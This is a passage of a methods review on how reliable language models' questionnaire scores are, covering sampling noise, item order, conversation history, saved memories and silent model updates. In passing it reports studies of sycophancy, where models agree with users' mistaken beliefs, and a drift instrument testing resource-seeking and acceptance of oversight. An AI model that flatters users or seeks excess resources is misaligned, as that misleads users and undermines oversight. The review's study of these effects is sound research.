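The rise from .55 to .93 comes from averaging 20 answers, and is roughly the gap between Plisiecki and colleagues' single items and Contreras's long scales. The drop to .36 comes only from comparing similar models. In the last two rows, a model's answers are equally noisy on two questionnaires, but the ICCs alone would make it look stable on one and erratic on the other. Llama 3's altruism answers, almost all of them 5, are an extreme case of the last row.

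Models also differ in noise, but the results show no clear trend toward steadier scores in newer models. In the persona retest, GPT-5.4 had an ICC of .93 and the newer GPT-5.5 had .87. Gemini 2.5 Pro had .79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had .73, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached .91. OpenAI's smallest models had the lowest ICCs in their family, with .67 for GPT-5.4-mini and .56 for GPT-5.4-nano. In the 2024 tests by Bodroža and colleagues, GPT-3.5 met the criterion on more than twice as many scales as its successor, GPT-4. These figures also depend on how different the items or personas were, so they are a poor guide to which model has the smallest run-to-run SD.

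The studies also used different settings, which makes their results harder to compare. Contreras sampled at a temperature of 1.0, as did Plisiecki and colleagues. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė kept reasoning to a minimum where a model allowed it and requested a temperature of 0.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 and the GPT-5 models ran at their providers' defaults, so even the ICCs in their table come from different settings. None of the three studies repeated its retest at a second temperature, so their results cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

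A high coefficient also applies only to the exact questionnaire that the researchers repeated. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same personas the items in English instead of Lithuanian, the items' mean answers shifted by 0.26 points on average, about five times the shift between two repeats in the same language.

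## What does earlier conversation do to the answers?

A model computes each answer from all the text in its context, including earlier questions and its answers to them. If a researcher asks an inventory's items one after another in the same conversation, the answers are not independent, and changing the order of the items can change the score.

This can happen without any randomness. Suppose a model at a temperature of zero answers 4 to "Is talkative" and 3 to "Is reserved" when it gets each statement in a fresh conversation. After reverse-scoring, the scale score is 3.5. In a shared conversation, its second answer tends to fit its first:

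- If "Is talkative" comes first, the model answers 4 and then 2, for a scale score of 4.0.
- If "Is reserved" comes first, the model answers 3 and then 3, for a scale score of 3.0.

Repeating either order 100 times would give a run-to-run SD of zero. Using each order in half of the runs would give an SD of 0.5, even though the model always gives the same answers to the same text.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traces such order effects to the model's internal workings. Disabling part of the model weakened the link between earlier and later answers, although in some models it also shifted the answers to questions asked alone. The effects can differ between models, between releases of the same model with different late-stage training, and between system prompts, so a researcher who finds that order hardly matters for one model can't assume the same for its successor.

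### Three designs

Published studies place very different amounts of text in front of an item.

| Design | Text before an item | What can influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each item in a fresh conversation | Instructions only | No earlier answers |
| Whole inventory in one conversation | Instructions, other items and earlier answers | Earlier answers, including unusual ones |
| Retest late in a conversation about something else | Instructions and the whole conversation | Anything the user or the model has written |

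Contreras sent each item separately, as did Shao and colleagues, while Sakai and colleagues asked theirs in sequence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė put all 68 items in one call, so the model received every item before it answered the first, and later items could affect earlier answers too.

Asking each item in a fresh conversation is the best way to estimate a model's expected answer, because nothing else the model has said can affect it. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, call this a "Disney World test", which they consider artificial because people normally use chatbots in longer conversations. That is a fair point about ordinary use, but people also rarely ask a chatbot 120 personality questions in a row. A retest late in a conversation about something else comes closer to what users experience.

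### Copying earlier answers

Giving a model the questionnaire twice in the same conversation is the least informative way to retest it, because the first answers are still in the context and the model can repeat them instead of answering the questions afresh.

Suppose a model answers an item with a 4 in 60% of fresh conversations and a 2 in the other 40%. Answers from two fresh conversations would match 52% of the time. If the item is instead asked twice in the same conversation, and the model copies its earlier answer 90% of the time and otherwise answers afresh, the two answers would match 95% of the time. The retest would suggest high reliability, but the first answer in a new conversation would still have a 40% chance of being a 2.

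An experiment by Sandhan and colleagues suggests that a model's earlier answers can strongly influence its later ones. They gave models 120 Big Five items with options from A (very accurate) to E (very inaccurate). The models normally chose C, the neutral option, only two or three times. When the researchers falsified the history so that every earlier answer was C, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose C 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to C completely.

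Always choosing C gives a score of exactly 3.00 on all five traits, whatever the answers would have been without the false history.

The experiment used old models and an extreme history in which every earlier answer was C. But every question was new to the model. In a same-conversation retest, the conversation already contains the identical question and the model's answer to it, which should make copying even easier.

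### Does a shared conversation make the answers steadier?

Sandhan and colleagues also compared asking items separately with asking them in a shared conversation, without altering the conversation history. They ran each of seven models three times and counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. They also measured how closely the five trait scores matched across runs, on an index from 0 to 100. One comparison used temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and another used three wordings of every item at a temperature of zero. Each cell below gives the result for separate items, then for a shared conversation.

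| Model | Three temperatures: identical answers (%) | Three temperatures: trait index | Three wordings: identical answers (%) | Three wordings: trait index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41 → 72 | 64 → 85 | 72 → 60 | 69 → 77 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71 → 90 | 84 → 92 | 54 → 85 | 82 → 80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90 → 93 | 93 → 89 | 58 → 65 | 79 → 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72 → 68 | 85 → 76 | 28 → 65 | 83 → 66 |
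| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 → 24 | 77 → 68 | 55 → 51 | 86 → 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88 → 94 | 83 → 93 | 47 → 73 | 76 → 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46 → 58 | 87 → 84 | 54 → 63 | 83 → 84 |

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that earlier conversation makes responses more consistent. Their results support this for single answers, which matched more often in five of the seven models in both comparisons. But trait scores agreed less in four of the seven models in both comparisons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of identical answers across wordings more than doubled, yet the trait scores agreed less.

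Correlated answers could explain this, because changes in the same direction do not cancel out in the trait score. The index is complicated and covers only three runs, so this explanation is worth testing but not established.

Conversation history also changed the scores, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Asking all the items in one conversation can therefore produce a score that repeats across runs but differs from the score the model gets when each item is asked separately.

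To find out which setting is more accurate, Sandhan and colleagues had the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. A shared conversation improved repeatability much more than accuracy. It raised the share of identical answers from 35% to 51% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 35% to 48% for GPT-4-Turbo, but reduced the average error against the human ratings only from 6.94 to 6.45 and from 6.67 to 6.42, respectively. Random answers had an error of 8.21.

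### Changing the order of the items

CAPE also compared a random item order, an order that grouped the items by trait, and one that rotated through the five traits. The trait profiles of the two GPT models barely changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the same two models that copied the planted Cs every time, changed a lot, especially when the items were grouped. Grouping puts a trait's items next to each other, so one unusual answer is more likely to affect the rest of that trait's score.

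To tell how much of a difference comes from question order, researchers need to know how much the answers change when the order stays the same. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) makes this comparison using a model that answered 36 survey items in a single call for each of 1,141 personas. Depending on the item, the answer changed for up to 14% of personas between two passes in the same order. With a separate random order for each persona, the figure rose to as much as 32%. Average scores on the five-point scales were also 0.05 to 0.30 higher under random order. Running only the fixed order many times would have given a precise estimate of the lower averages without showing that they depended on the order.

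The largest study of item order is PERSIST, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026). Its methods section lists 29 models with between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters, though the abstract gives the number as 25. The main experiments used only 23 of them, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Only a comparison of reasoning included the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models.

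The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models received one statement at a time and replied with a single digit, and their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Tosato and colleagues repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders. They also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each statement, which two of the researchers checked and improved.

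Tosato and colleagues' main measure is the question-level SD, the standard deviation of the answers to one item over all the runs. It was lower in larger models, but they report values above 0.3 even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. Only one model in their main experiments, Llama 3.1 405B, is that large.

An item has a question-level SD of 0.3 if it gets a 4 in 90% of orders and a 5 in the other 10%. A scale score would vary less. With eight items that each had an SD of 0.3 and correlated with one another at 0.3, its SD would be about 0.19. PERSIST's 0.3 is therefore not comparable with the 0.37 that Sakai and colleagues found for GPT-5's Extraversion, which is the SD of a scale score.

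Tosato and colleagues tested several other possible influences on the spread:

- Rewriting the items for chatbots made no significant difference. For example, they replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects".
- Paraphrasing added variation beyond that from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones.
- Telling a model to act as a Buddhist monk or a teacher lowered the SD. A persona with schizophrenia raised it, while an antisocial persona had no significant effect.

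Tosato and colleagues report in their abstract that "misaligned" personas generally had higher variability, but only the schizophrenia persona showed a significant increase. They based that persona on diagnostic criteria, which include disorganised thinking, so the models may have answered inconsistently because they were following the description.

### History and reasoning in PERSIST

Reordering cannot affect items asked in separate conversations, so Tosato and colleagues measured the effect of history by comparing answers to paraphrased items in separate conversations with answers in a shared one. History greatly increased the SD of the answers in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones.

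This pattern fits most of CAPE's results. Changing the wording in a shared conversation can affect the current answer both directly and by changing earlier answers that the model then builds on. For a small model, these effects may add up. A larger model may be better at using its earlier answers as a guide to the character it has been describing. In CAPE, too, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B answered paraphrased items more consistently with conversation history, while Llama 3.1 8B answered them slightly less consistently.

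Tosato and colleagues report p-values below .001 for a group of four large models (two Llama and two Qwen). Their test can't produce a two-sided p-value below .125 from four pairs, so it must have counted individual items. The results are therefore good evidence about these four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

Reasoning generally made answers vary more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models answered less consistently at higher levels of reasoning effort, and reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more than non-reasoning versions. With reasoning, the final digit also became more certain in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models. Both results would be expected if different samples of reasoning lead to different answers, each almost certain once the reasoning is finished.

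These runs used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero, and each run put the items in a different order. The spread therefore combines sampling noise with the effect of order. The DeepSeek comparison is between two separate models, V3 and R1, so other differences between them may also have affected the results.

### Do models lack the foundations for consistency?

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". Their results do not support such a broad claim.

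Every run outside the reasoning comparison used a temperature of zero, so identical prompts would have produced the same single-digit answers, except for occasional changes from rounding. The spread therefore comes mainly from the researchers' changes to the prompts. It measures sensitivity to order and wording, and gives almost no information about how much a score varies when the prompt stays the same.

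A temperature of zero also distorts the measured size of these effects. If two answers are nearly tied, a new item order can change the answer by a whole point even though the expected answer barely moves. A larger shift in the probabilities can also leave the answer unchanged. Running each order several times at an ordinary temperature, or reading the token probabilities, would have shown how far the expected answers moved.

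Tosato and colleagues note that the SD may fall with model size because larger models give more extreme answers, which creates a ceiling effect, and not because their answers are more stable. On a five-point scale, an item with an average of 3 can have an SD as high as 2, but an item with an average of 4.9 cannot exceed 0.62. A falling SD is therefore weak evidence that larger models have better foundations, and an SD above 0.3 is weak evidence that they lack them.

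When the Buddhist persona or the conversation history made a model's answers steadier, the prompt had changed but the architecture had not. This suggests that the architecture does not rule out consistency.

It is also unclear whether people would do better by this measure. In Henry and colleagues' human data, answers to single items correlated at .65 over two weeks. If answers to an item have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 across people, this correlation implies an error of about 0.59 points per answer, compared with an SD somewhat above 0.3 for the models. The comparison is rough, because the human figure includes changes in mood over two weeks and the models' figure includes variation across 250 item orders.

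PERSIST's practical warning is better supported. Users won't all ask their questions in the same order or the same words, so a score from one fixed prompt may not describe the answers they get. Researchers who ask items in sequence should randomise the order and report how much the score changes.

### Retests late in a conversation

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this design, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. For each of nine models, they had two copies discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regrets and death, in 20 conversations. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, they gave the model 14 questionnaires with the conversation so far in its context.

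Choi and colleagues counted a scale as stable if its scores did not differ significantly between these three points. Of 40 scales, 23 were stable in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 7 in Llama 3.1 405B and 5 in GPT-4o. Assigning a persona raised the number for Llama 3.1 405B to 10 or 16, depending on the type of persona, but made little difference to GPT-4o.

They attribute the size effect to what the models wrote. Larger models invented memories and feelings, which then became part of the text their later answers were based on, whereas small models often replied that they were only an AI. This is plausible, but the counting method may exaggerate the difference, because a noisy model is less likely to show a statistically significant change and so can look stable even if its answers shifted.

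The finding that larger models drift more may be compatible with PERSIST, where history made the larger models more consistent, because the two studies used very different histories. A model that makes good use of its context could stay close to its earlier questionnaire answers in PERSIST and take up newly invented memories in the other study.

More recent models also change their answers after long conversations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. The models' choices in tool-use tasks changed in line with their stated beliefs, so the effect went beyond questionnaire answers. Interpreting these figures also requires knowing how much the answers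 change without any conversation in between. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, about 30% of the answers to three anxiety items differed on an exact repeat.

An assigned persona can make a model's self-reports much steadier. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model talked about its workday with a neutral partner for 18 turns and completed an ADHD questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18. Three of the seven models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) also acted as observers and rated the symptoms in every conversation, including their own, from the text alone. Scores range from 0 to 36.

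| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None assigned | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports of the high and moderate personas hardly changed, while observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms. For the high persona, the observer rating fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 but by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

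A model that fills in the same questionnaire three times can give stable answers without copying its earlier ones. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a follow-up with simulated students, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation at each test, then continued the original without it. The model never saw its earlier questionnaire answers, yet in free conversation the high persona's self-report changed by only 0.1 points between turns 3 and 9, while the observer rating fell by 4.0 points.

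The steady self-reports more likely come from the persona description, which stays in the context throughout, so the model can use it at every test. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue that the model does more than repeat its instructions, because items such as "I avoid new challenges because I lack faith in my abilities" have no direct counterpart in the description. The model does have to work out an answer, but it works from the same description each time, much as the simulated employees' answers in the earlier retest depended on one line of their profile.

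The observer ratings may have fallen because free conversation moved away from situations in which attention problems would show, rather than because the models lost the persona. When the conversation partner instead asked fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the high persona's rating fell by only 0.1 points.

Two details of the *Stable Personas* results limit what they show about a model without a persona. The average for "none assigned" rose by just 0.4 points, but it combines models whose scores moved in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 12.4 to 15.6, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 16.3 to 13.8. The first test also came after six turns, so it could not show any earlier shift. In a separate experiment, where models took the questionnaire after writing a single account of a workday, the moderate persona averaged 18.5, which is 1.7 points above its score at turn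 6. That gap is larger than any later change in its average. The tasks differed, so this is only a hint that the conversation had already had an effect by turn 6.

Self-reports can also drift while a model plays a persona. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, had five models play patients from published case histories. Each model answered nine scripted questions about food and eating, and completed an eating-disorder questionnaire after every third answer. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose between the first and last questionnaires in four of the five models.

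| Model | Change in overall score | Change in dietary restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.22 | +0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.21 | +0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |

Haase and colleagues call the rise clinically small, but for Gemini and Claude it is about as large as the standard deviation of scores across independent conversations, which was only about 0.2. Averaging about 100 conversations per model made even the smaller changes detectable.

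Most of the rise came from questions about dietary restraint, such as following food rules. Scores for worries about weight and body shape were already close to the maximum in most models, so they had little room to rise. The conversation itself may also have raised the scores. By the last test, the model had written several passages about resisting pizza or avoiding food at a work lunch, and it could draw on these when it next described itself. Haase and colleagues randomised the order of the topics, so the drift can't come from one topic always being last.

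### Saved memories in a new chat

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes two kinds of memory that ChatGPT carries into new chats: details users ask it to save, and insights it gathers from past chats. Both were on by default. Custom instructions, which users write themselves, also apply to every conversation.

The best evidence on how earlier text affects answers comes from studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in all 14 models. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, although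 information about the user did not increase it in GPT-5.1.

If opinion questionnaires work the same way, two researchers could give the same model the same items and get different scores because their accounts contain different memories. Each researcher might still get nearly the same score every time.

Stored answers could also produce false agreement across separate chats. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems on conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief. With Zep, the model later went along with the mistake on moral questions 24.8% of the time if the assistant had supported it, and 15.7% if the assistant had objected. Zep therefore seems to store what the assistant said as well as what the user said. With another system, Mem0, the assistant's earlier response made almost no difference (43.7% and 42.1%).

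A memory system like Zep might record that the assistant described itself as reserved, and the model could then repeat that description in a retest weeks later. Researchers who leave memory on may be unable to check whether this happened. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports that OpenAI's help pages did not explain how ChatGPT selects memories from past chats.

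## What happens to scores when the model is updated?

Two scores collected a month apart may differ because the provider changed the system in between, as well as because of run-to-run noise. Researchers can't tell whether the system changed from the scores alone; they also need to measure how much scores vary between runs. Suppose a model scores 3.2 for Extraversion in September and 3.5 in October. Noise easily explains the gap if the model's run-to-run SD is 0.3, but if the SD is 0.03, something has almost certainly changed.

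### What a model name refers to

A snapshot is a dated, nominally fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can switch from one version to another. In November 2023, OpenAI's alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from 13 June. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation that announced a move to a newer snapshot in December. Researchers who sent the same questionnaire to gpt-3.5-turbo before and after the move would have tested two different snapshots.

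A model name without a date can be an alias or a snapshot. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company's aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5 still works this way, but from the 4.6 generation on, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic promises not to change its weights or configuration. An alias can also point to one model in a family. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, the most capable of three models released in July 2026.

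Chat apps add layers that can change even if the model doesn't. The app has a system prompt, may search the web, and may route requests to different models or configurations without telling the user. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, note that companies don't consistently disclose changes to system prompts, and that separate filters can alter or block a request before it reaches the model.

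Requesting a dated snapshot directly from the provider's API avoids most of these problems, but going through an intermediary leaves some doubt about whether the model changed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, blames a silent update for a result that disappeared between May and June on a dated GPT-4o snapshot. But Liu reached the model through an intermediary, and the result returned in a rerun in late June, so a fault in that service is at least as plausible.

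### Thirty days of retests

The most detailed retest of this kind covers chat apps, where users have the least control. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two reasoning-effort settings.

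Each chatbot rated the long-term effects of 40 past presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5, and gave a confidence rating and a short comment for each. One prompt contained all the actions and another all the reforms. Vasilyev submitted each prompt twice a day, back to back, in fresh temporary chats. Both runs on a given day used the same random item order, and the next day used a new one.

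The study's design would also suit a personality inventory well, although the study didn't use one. The paired runs measure the noise on every day of the study, so Vasilyev could compare any later change with it. The table shows the average absolute difference between two scores for the same action. For example, if a chatbot scores an action +2 in one run and +3 in the other, the difference is 1.

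| Comparison | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Same day, same item order: Claude models and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same day, same item order: Mistral | 0.55 |
| Extra difference on the next day, with a new item order | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Further increase up to 25 days apart, all except Mistral | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Total at 25 days apart, all except Mistral | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots on the same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

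The two Opus settings are an exception to the last row, as they differed from each other by only 0.38.

Most of the difference between scores 25 days apart also appeared between runs a few minutes apart. The next-day increase is probably due to item order. Vasilyev argues that one more day of news can hardly change the assessment of a policy from years ago, and every chatbot showed the increase. The study can't confirm this explanation because the day and the item order always changed together. A third daily run with a new order would have separated their effects.

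The small increase after the first day suggests that most of these systems were fairly steady, but the average difference between single answers can miss some changes. Suppose a chatbot scores an action +2 in half of its runs and +3 in the other half, so that two runs differ by 0.5 on average. An update then raises the share of +3 to 80%. The expected score rises by 0.3, but an answer from before the update and one from after it still differ by 0.5 on average. To detect such a shift, a researcher has to average the answers from each period and then compare the averages.

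Scores for some actions also drifted more than the average. After 25 days, the scores for a quarter of the actions had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points, and for Mistral by more than 1.15. A researcher interested in one item can't assume its score is as stable as the rest.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Vasilyev found three episodes in which the service itself seems to have changed. The clearest was at Mistral, where the app's incognito mode became "Temporary chat" on 27 September and the separate Think option disappeared a day later. Mistral was moving accounts to a new version of its app and did not state which model the new version used.

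| Mistral's answers | Days 1–14 | Days 15–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Average confidence in action scores (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average reform score (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Average comment length for actions (characters) | 31 | 90 |
| Difference between same-day runs (actions) | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The daily figures for confidence and comment length did not overlap between the two periods, which noise would be very unlikely to produce. The last row also shows that the figure of 0.55 given earlier for Mistral's same-day noise is an average over a noisier system and a steadier one, so it describes neither. Researchers therefore need to check for a sudden change like this before pooling runs from several weeks into one run-to-run SD.

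Claude Sonnet 5 changed without any visible sign in the app. Vasilyev asked it every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and its average reform score was 3.41 instead of 3.67. Its scores for the actions barely changed.

Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether this could be a coincidence. If the reported cutoff were unrelated to the answers, other sets of six days from the 29 in the comparison should often show a similar gap. Of the 475,020 possible sets, only about 4 in 10,000 gave a gap in reform scores at least as large as the real one. The test treats the days as interchangeable, which is doubtful because neighbouring days may resemble each other for other reasons. The best evidence comes from 22 September, in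 the middle of the episode, when Sonnet reported a January cutoff again for one day and its comment length returned to normal.

Asking a model for its cutoff date is easy to add to a retest, and a sudden change in the answer is a reason to look more closely, although Vasilyev acknowledges that the answer does not reliably identify the model. On 28 September, Sonnet gave both dates at different times of day, so the service may have been sending requests to two different systems.

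In the third episode, Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral answers at both effort settings on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. The share of actions scored zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with no more than 2.5% at other times. Asking for the cutoff would have missed this change, because Opus reported the same one throughout. Its comments also stayed their usual length. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to test Opus 5. The cause is unknown. Anthropic's promise to keep the configuration fixed covers model names in its API, so it doesn't rule out a change in the chat app.

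The evidence for this episode is slightly weaker because Vasilyev noticed the unusual days in the answers themselves. Comparing days chosen for being unusual with the remaining days would be bound to show a difference, so the formal test compares all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the later ones. Eleven of the 12 measures differed significantly. The daily averages for the two effort settings also had a correlation of .93, which would be hard to explain if each had varied by chance.

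Episodes like this can make a two-session retest misleading. At the lower effort setting, the average size of Opus's action scores was 2.04 on the unusual days, 2.80 on the other days before the release and 2.81 afterwards. A researcher who tested it on 16 and 30 September would probably have concluded that its scores had become more extreme, but would have found no change if the first test had been on 14 September. Repeating the test within each session would not have helped, because all the runs on 16 September would have come from the same temporary system.

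Other monitoring projects have found similar jumps. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some of which no public announcement explained. Metaxa and Engler describe a weekly monitor, AI Watchman, that recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on one topic in September 2025. The refusal rate was back to normal a week later, so monthly tests could easily have missed the rise.

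Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay the same from questions whose answers could reasonably change with events. This distinction matters for questionnaires about public affairs. If a model with web search changes its answer about inflation, it may have found newer figures. News should not change its answer to "Start conversations", so a lasting shift on such an item points more clearly to a change in the system.

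### Questionnaire scores across versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 questions from public opinion polls to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between the two versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and the answers disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June. The change between versions was about four times the larger of these run-to-run differences. However, the temperature was only 0.1, so some of the 27% may be nearly tied answers that flipped.

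GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often responded that it had no personal opinions. Any overall score for June would be based on about 330 questions, so it would not be comparable with the March score.

An update can also leave scale scores almost unchanged. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores remained stable across two model versions over about four months. This result is compatible with the 27% figure, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in a scale score.

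*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for comparing the size of a score change with run-to-run noise. The team gave dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test 100 times each. The test has 62 items and produces an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10.

| Score | GPT-3.5: mean (run-to-run SD) | GPT-4: mean (run-to-run SD) | Chance that one GPT-4 run scores higher than one GPT-3.5 run |
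|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | −6.59 (0.78) | −5.40 (0.43) | 91% |
| Social | −6.07 (0.73) | −4.74 (0.34) | 95% |

With 100 runs per model, the average scores clearly differ, but a single run of each would occasionally have ranked the models in the opposite order.

The lower scores may reflect a new answering style at least as much as new positions. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 31% of its answers, and GPT-4 for only 3%. A model that only replaces each strong answer with the milder one on the same side will score closer to zero on both scales.

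There is a hint of this in the same study's personality results. GPT-4 scored 75.1% for Openness, 75.0% for Conscientiousness and 75.2% for Agreeableness, all lower than GPT-3.5's scores, and it never used the two strongest options. If the percentages run from the lowest possible score to the highest, a model that chose the milder option in the trait's direction on every item would score exactly 75%. But Neuroticism rose from 46.6% to 67.3%, away from the middle of the scale, so milder answers can't explain the whole change in profile.

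Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, turned this comparison into a general framework and added GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The framework requires dated model names, several prompts for each questionnaire, and statistical tests for bias in each version and drift between versions. Across 4,000 generated answers, they found clear political shifts, and newer models appeared less left-leaning. Reporting how often each version picks the extreme options would help separate a change in position from a change in answering style.

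Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using the same political test. Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, reports that they collected 3,000 responses per model from three accounts at the default settings. All the versions stayed in the same quarter of the political map, but newer ones were further to the right. Desmarais (2025) reports that they repeated the 62 questions more than 3,000 times with each model. If the SD were 0.78, the largest that Weber and colleagues found for either model without an assigned role, the average of that many complete runs would have a standard error of about 0.01. Almost any difference between versions would be statistically significant, so the size of the shift matters much more than its p-value.

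These studies compare named versions, whereas *Changing Tunes* (2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, collecting weekly answers to 200 questions on 12 political topics. It reports a small drift to the right overall, larger for some topics and models, and more hedging over time. The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that they weren't just weekly noise, even though the overall drift was small. However, the questions came from real changes in regulation, so some answers may have changed because the facts did.

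### The null test

A null test compares two samples from an unchanged model, just as a researcher would compare the old version with the new one. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the samples shows how much apparent change noise can produce. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they ran each version twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes the null test a standard part of the method and criticises earlier studies of deployed models for not stating how small a change they could detect.

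Kaplan tested whether models seek more resources than a task needs, accept human oversight and refuse harmful requests. The resource test had 30 questions, each paraphrased six ways, and another model classified the free-text replies. Kaplan ran all the tests twice on each of 40 set-ups, which differed in the model, its extra training or its reasoning setting. On the resource questions, the share of acceptable replies typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 set-ups, the number expected by chance alone.

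The result shows that Kaplan's intervals were about the right width. If 15 of the 40 had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow, and many apparent changes after an update would have been false alarms.

Changes in personality scores can also be compared with the changes that occur when the test is simply repeated. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) studied whether simulated characters change after life events. When characters repeated a Big Five inventory with no event in between, their trait scores changed by 0.025 to 0.080 points on average, depending on the model. After an event and written reflection, they changed by 0.100 to 0.237 points, which was 1.6 to 9.0 times the change without an event across the eight models. A change of 0.1 points can therefore be strong evidence of a real change in one model and weak evidence in another.

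This example uses invented scores to show how a null test works for an update. A researcher gives a snapshot an inventory 20 times, repeats this a week later, and then tests the snapshot's successor 20 times. The run-to-run SD is 0.30 for both traits.

| Sample (mean of 20 runs) | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot, first week | 3.40 | 4.10 |
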